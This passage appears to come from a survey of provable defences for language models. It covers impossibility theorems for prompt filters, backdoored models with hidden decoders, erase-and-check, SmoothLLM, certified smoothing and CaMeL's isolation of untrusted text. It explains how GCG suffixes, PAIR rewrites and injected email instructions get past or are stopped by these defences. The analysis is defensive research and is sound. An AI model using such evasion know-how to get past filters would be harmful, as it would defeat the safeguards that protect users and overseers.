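G > ℓ · (K + 1)

G is how fast the score rises at the threshold in some direction. K is the largest factor by which the rewriter can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most the score changes per unit of distance the rewriter moves a prompt. In the example all three are 1, so the condition fails. It can hold only if the rewriter moves prompts in directions in which the danger changes relatively slowly, which a good designer would try to avoid.

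In their experiment, they mapped the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, according to how indirectly a prompt asks for something unsafe and how much it appeals to authority. They then simulated rewriters by moving points on the grid, without rewriting any actual prompts. One simulated rewriter moved points almost at right angles (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which the danger fell fastest. It left 68 cells unsafe, of which the theorem had predicted three. Another rewriter, which could move each point by up to eight cells, roughly to the nearest safe one, left none of the 82 cells unsafe. The theorem did not apply to this rewriter because it was not continuous.

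Real text is not continuous either, because it changes by whole tokens. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space, where the theorem holds. But the prompt at the threshold may then not correspond to any text a user could type.

They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts alone and makes every output safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. For example, it might replace a request for bomb-making instructions with a question about the history of mining, which it would leave unchanged if a user asked it directly. Bhatt and colleagues accept that this loss of information is how the defence works. Any system for detecting attackers therefore has to use the original prompt.

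The theorem does not cover refusal, because refusal is discontinuous. A filter that passes every prompt scoring below 0.5 and replaces the rest with a fixed refusal is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but its output jumps at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues say their result does not cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, retraining or human review. This fits poorly with their introduction, which includes classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study.

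Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that prompts form a connected space or that useful defences are continuous.

### Some model, or this model?

The theorem about prompt filters shows that there is at least one model that no fast external filter can protect. A developer usually wants to know whether a filter can protect a particular model, which may have nothing in common with the one in the proof. Similarly, exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, but the best verifiers still solve most competition problems.

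An impossibility result for one model is still enough to refute a promise about all models. If time-lock puzzles exist, a company cannot truthfully claim that its fast prompt filter will protect every model a customer connects to it.

A contrived model is a realistic threat to a customer who doesn't trust the provider, because the provider chooses the model. Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a dishonest provider supplying a loan classifier, but such a provider could instead supply a language model with a hidden decoder. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with more computing time than the model cannot recognise the attacker's prompts.

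The theorem of Wolf and colleagues covers every model that meets its conditions, but applying it to a particular model would first require showing that the model contains an ill-behaved part that has positive weight and stays different from the rest. At present, the most convincing way to show that a model is vulnerable is to find a prompt that works, which doesn't require the theorem. The theorem is mainly useful for explaining why more training of the same type might only make the successful prompt slightly longer.

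The trilemma applies only to systems that rely on a continuous rewriter and never refuse. None of the three theorems proves that a specific model cannot be protected at all. Such a proof would have to rule out every defence the model's developer could use, including retraining, refusal and filters that read the model's internal computations.

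## Guarantees that can be proved for language-model systems

Proofs are possible for some claims narrower than "no prompt gets a harmful reply". One kind of proof assumes a limit on how an attacker can alter a harmful request, much as a perturbation budget limits changes to an image. Another kind restricts the claim to the actions a system can take, whatever text it reads. Each kind leaves some attacks uncovered and has its own drawbacks.

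### Erase-and-check

GCG and similar attacks leave the harmful request unchanged and add a suffix, a run of tokens that stops the model from refusing. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence against such suffixes that uses a filter to label text as harmful or harmless. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If it flags any of these versions, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

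Suppose the filter flags a certain harmful request, and an attacker adds six tokens to the end of it. With d = 20, one of the versions is the prompt without its last six tokens, which is the original request. The filter flags that version, so the attack fails whichever six tokens the attacker chose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 21 checks cover all 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

This improves on the filter alone. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack one of their filters directly, 20-token suffixes made it label every harmful prompt as safe.

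However, the guarantee inherits the filter's errors. A filter made by prompting Llama 2 caught 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. No suffix within the limit can lower that rate, so the certified accuracy is also 92%. But the other 8% get past the filter without any suffix. A second filter, trained from a small language model, DistilBERT, caught all 120 of its test requests. A sample of that size shows, with 95% confidence, only that the filter misses fewer than about 2.5% of similar requests.

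Attackers can also send requests unlike those in AdvBench, which are short and blunt. If an attacker rewrites an AdvBench request as a scene in a story, the result counts as a new request, and the guarantee applies only if the filter catches the new wording on its own. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself for future work.

### False alarms and cost

The guarantee makes some false alarms unavoidable. Suppose someone asks, "How do I build a bomb disposal robot?" Removing the last two words leaves "How do I build a bomb?" If the filter catches that shorter question, erase-and-check has to block the harmless one too, because an attacker could have produced the same text by adding two words to a harmful request.

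Each extra check gives the filter another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The measured rates were much lower, below 3% with Llama 2 and below 2% with DistilBERT when erasing up to 30 tokens. But the harmless test prompts averaged only about 15 tokens, so many of the shortened versions had little or no text left to flag, which made the test easier than it would be with long documents.

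The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20 added tokens, it takes 21 checks to cover suffixes and about 1,800 to cover a single block inserted anywhere. If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, it takes more than 10^20. Even on short prompts, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of GCG's attacks in under 0.03 seconds each, but it gives no guarantee.

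Erase-and-check can cover long suffixes because it labels a prompt harmful if even one version is flagged. If it required a majority of versions to be flagged, it could cover suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. One flag is enough because the guarantee covers only harmful prompts made to look harmless. It does not stop an attacker from making a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that no user would want to do that to their own prompt. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, but someone who writes a document that an assistant will read could make the assistant reject it this way.

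### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the voting idea behind Gaussian smoothing to prompts. The defence makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge classifies each reply as a successful jailbreak or not. The system then returns a reply whose classification matches the majority.

Suppose each of five copies independently defeats the attack with probability 0.8. The vote defeats it when at least three copies do, which has probability

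10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The calculation is sound because the system alters each copy independently. But voting helps only if most copies defeat the attack. If each copy had a 0.4 probability of defeating it, the vote would succeed only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single copy.

Robey and colleagues calculate the probability that the attack fails on a single copy by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. The probability is then the chance that the random changes hit at least k characters of the suffix. In their tests on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix. The attack then fails on about 99% of copies if k is 5, but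 on only about 40% if k is 10, in which case voting across copies further lowers the chance of stopping the attack.

The value of k depends on the suffix and the model. Developers can choose how many copies SmoothLLM makes and how many characters it changes, but the attacker chooses the suffix. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only suffixes that are fragile enough, and an attacker can look for one that isn't. By contrast, erase-and-check's guarantee covers every suffix up to a given length, and Gaussian smoothing's covers every attack up to a given size.

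GCG's suffixes are fragile. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies with randomly replaced characters, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open chat model, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. But PAIR's rewritten requests depend on their meaning, which a few typing errors seldom change. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. Robey and colleagues also built an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the ordinary one. Since PAIR was already the stronger attack on this defence, that result is little evidence of how well the best possible attack would do.

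SmoothLLM runs the model N times for every prompt, and the changed characters make ordinary questions harder for the model to read. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in 20 copies of each question lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak removed the loss on a different test, but the certificate does not cover this variant because the model then answers the attacker's exact prompt.

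### A weaker assumption about the attack

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really fail once enough characters change. On 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

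where k is the number of changed characters. About 1.3% of attempts would therefore succeed however many characters change, which contradicts the original assumption.

They replace it with "(k, ε)-unstable", which means that once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

(1 − ε) · (probability that at least k characters of the suffix change)

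In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the defence changes 24. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six characters, so k = 6 and ε = 0.05. The formula then gives at least 0.93 for one copy and more than 0.98 for a vote of three.

This assumption is more realistic, but it describes only known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a separate curve for each combination of model, attack and type of change, and assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. A developer who measures ε on GCG therefore has no guarantee against PAIR or against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

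The fitted curve is misleading because it averages over many suffixes, while the definition concerns a single one. Averages mislead in the same way for repeated attempts. If 5% of suffixes work on every altered copy and the rest work on none, voting would not stop any of that 5%, so the 0.98 figure could be too high even for the attacks in the sample.

### Certified semantic smoothing

A proof about majority votes can avoid assumptions about the attack. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a method they call certified semantic smoothing, which hides randomly chosen tokens in copies of the user's message instead of changing characters. The model sees, for example, 70% of the tokens in each copy and either refuses or complies, and the majority decides the outcome. The researchers also fine-tune the model to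 recognise harmful requests from partial text.

Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens of a harmful request. In some copies, all the replaced tokens are hidden, so the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack and gives the same answer. Call the share of such copies ρ. The attack can affect only the remaining 1 − ρ. If the model refused a share p of the copies of the original request, refusal is certain to win the vote after the attack when

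p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2

This argument works for every choice of replacement tokens, so it avoids SmoothLLM's main weakness. However, since p is at most 1, ρ has to be above one half. If the model receives 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. A worst-case model that refuses every copy of the original request, but complies whenever it receives that token, would comply on 70% of the copies and so win the majority vote. The method therefore can't guarantee anything at this setting, even for one replaced token.

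Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report that half of the requests have a guarantee for eight or more replaced tokens at 70%. An error in the February 2026 version of the paper explains at least part of the difference. The theorem requires the lead of refusal over compliance to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the threshold derived in its proof is 2 − 2ρ, which is equivalent to the condition above. The theorem as stated is false, because the example of the single replaced token satisfies its condition and still loses the vote.

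The next table compares the reported guarantees with the most the corrected condition allows for a 100-token message. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing would score 25%.

| Tokens the model sees | Reported median guarantee | Most that the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 tokens | 0 tokens | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | 0 tokens | 65.8% |
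| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |

A guarantee against six replaced tokens would thus remove most of the model's ability to answer exam questions. It would also not cover GCG, which adds tokens instead of replacing them. The measured fall in GCG's success rate, from 84.2% to 1.2%, does not depend on the theorem, but it is evidence about one attack, not a proof.

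### Separating decisions from untrusted text

A developer can prove a much stronger guarantee against prompt injection by no longer trying to make the model itself resistant. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream, but ordinary code around it can keep them apart. The software developer Simon Willison proposed two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and decides what to do, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no access to tools such as email.

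CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It also labels every value, such as an address or a file, with where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against rules written in code and allows or denies the call.

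Suppose a user says, "Send Priya the document she asks for in her latest email." The privileged model writes this plan before any model has read the email:

1. Fetch Priya's latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the document and the address to send it to.
3. Find the document.
4. Send it to that address.

Instructions that an attacker hides in the email can't make the assistant delete the inbox or send a resignation letter, because the plan has no such step and nothing in the email can add one. This holds even if the quarantined model follows the instructions completely, since it can only return a name and an address.

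Separating the two models would not by itself stop an attacker from stealing a file. The quarantined model could return "payroll" and the attacker's address, and the plan would send the payroll file there. Under CaMeL's rules, if the record for the payroll file lists only the finance team as permitted readers, the interpreter will not send it to anyone else. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise gives altered recipients and file names as examples of what the rules can block.

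The injected text can still do some damage:

- It can name the wrong document, as long as the rules allow the recipient to read it.
- It can name a document that doesn't exist, so that the task fails.
- If the plan says to do one thing for an urgent email and another for a routine one, it can influence which of the two happens.
- If the user asked for a summary, it can put false statements in the summary, such as a new bank account for an invoice, and the user may act on them.

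The guarantee holds for every possible email, so it needs no perturbation budget. This is possible because it concerns which actions the system takes and where data goes, and ordinary code controls both. But it assumes that the plan matches what the user wanted, that the interpreter has no bugs, and that the records and rules are correct. A rule that lets anyone read the payroll file, for example, would leave that file unprotected despite the proof. The design also assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it does not protect against jailbreaks.

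### What the separation costs

An assistant of this kind can't carry out a request such as "Do whatever Priya's email asks", because the privileged model can't plan the steps without knowing what the email says. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) accepts this kind of limit. Its abstract, quoted on Willison's weblog, proposes designs that explicitly prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" and describes the result as a valuable trade-off between usefulness and security.

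CaMeL appears to lose little task performance on AgentDojo's office and travel tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports much better security than Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching at a "comparatively modest utility cost", and predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. These results don't show how CaMeL performs on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. The security results also matter less than the argument from CaMeL's design, because other defences have stopped AgentDojo's standard attacks and then failed against adaptive ones.

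The same paper applies CaMeL to systems in which several agents pass messages to one another. An instruction injected into a database, for example, can reach the agent that queries the database and then the agent that coordinates the work. CaMeL treats the instruction as untrusted data in both places, so the instruction can't change either agent's plan.

CaMeL applies its rules only when the plan reaches a tool call, so refusing a call can leave a task half finished. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The aim is to verify plans before they run, including that a required step will eventually happen.

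### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the proof establishes | Main assumption | Attacks covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | the system still flags a harmful request after the attack | the filter catches the request on its own | any suffix of up to d tokens | d extra filter checks, more false alarms |
| SmoothLLM | a minimum probability that the vote defeats the attack | changing k characters of the suffix stops the attack, always or with probability 1 − ε | only suffixes with this weakness | N runs of the model, lower accuracy |
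| Certified semantic smoothing, with the corrected condition | refusal still wins the vote | the model refuses nearly all partial copies of the request | replacement of a few tokens, if the model sees less than half of the message | many runs of the model, much lower accuracy |
| CaMeL | untrusted text can't add actions or break the data rules | the plan, interpreter, records and rules are correct | any text in the material the system reads | tasks that need no new plan after reading, rules that someone has to write |

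CaMeL's assumptions are mostly about ordinary software, which developers can inspect, test and repair. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how the attacker behaves, which developers can't control. Erase-and-check is between the two, because developers can improve its filter but can't list every way of wording a harmful request.
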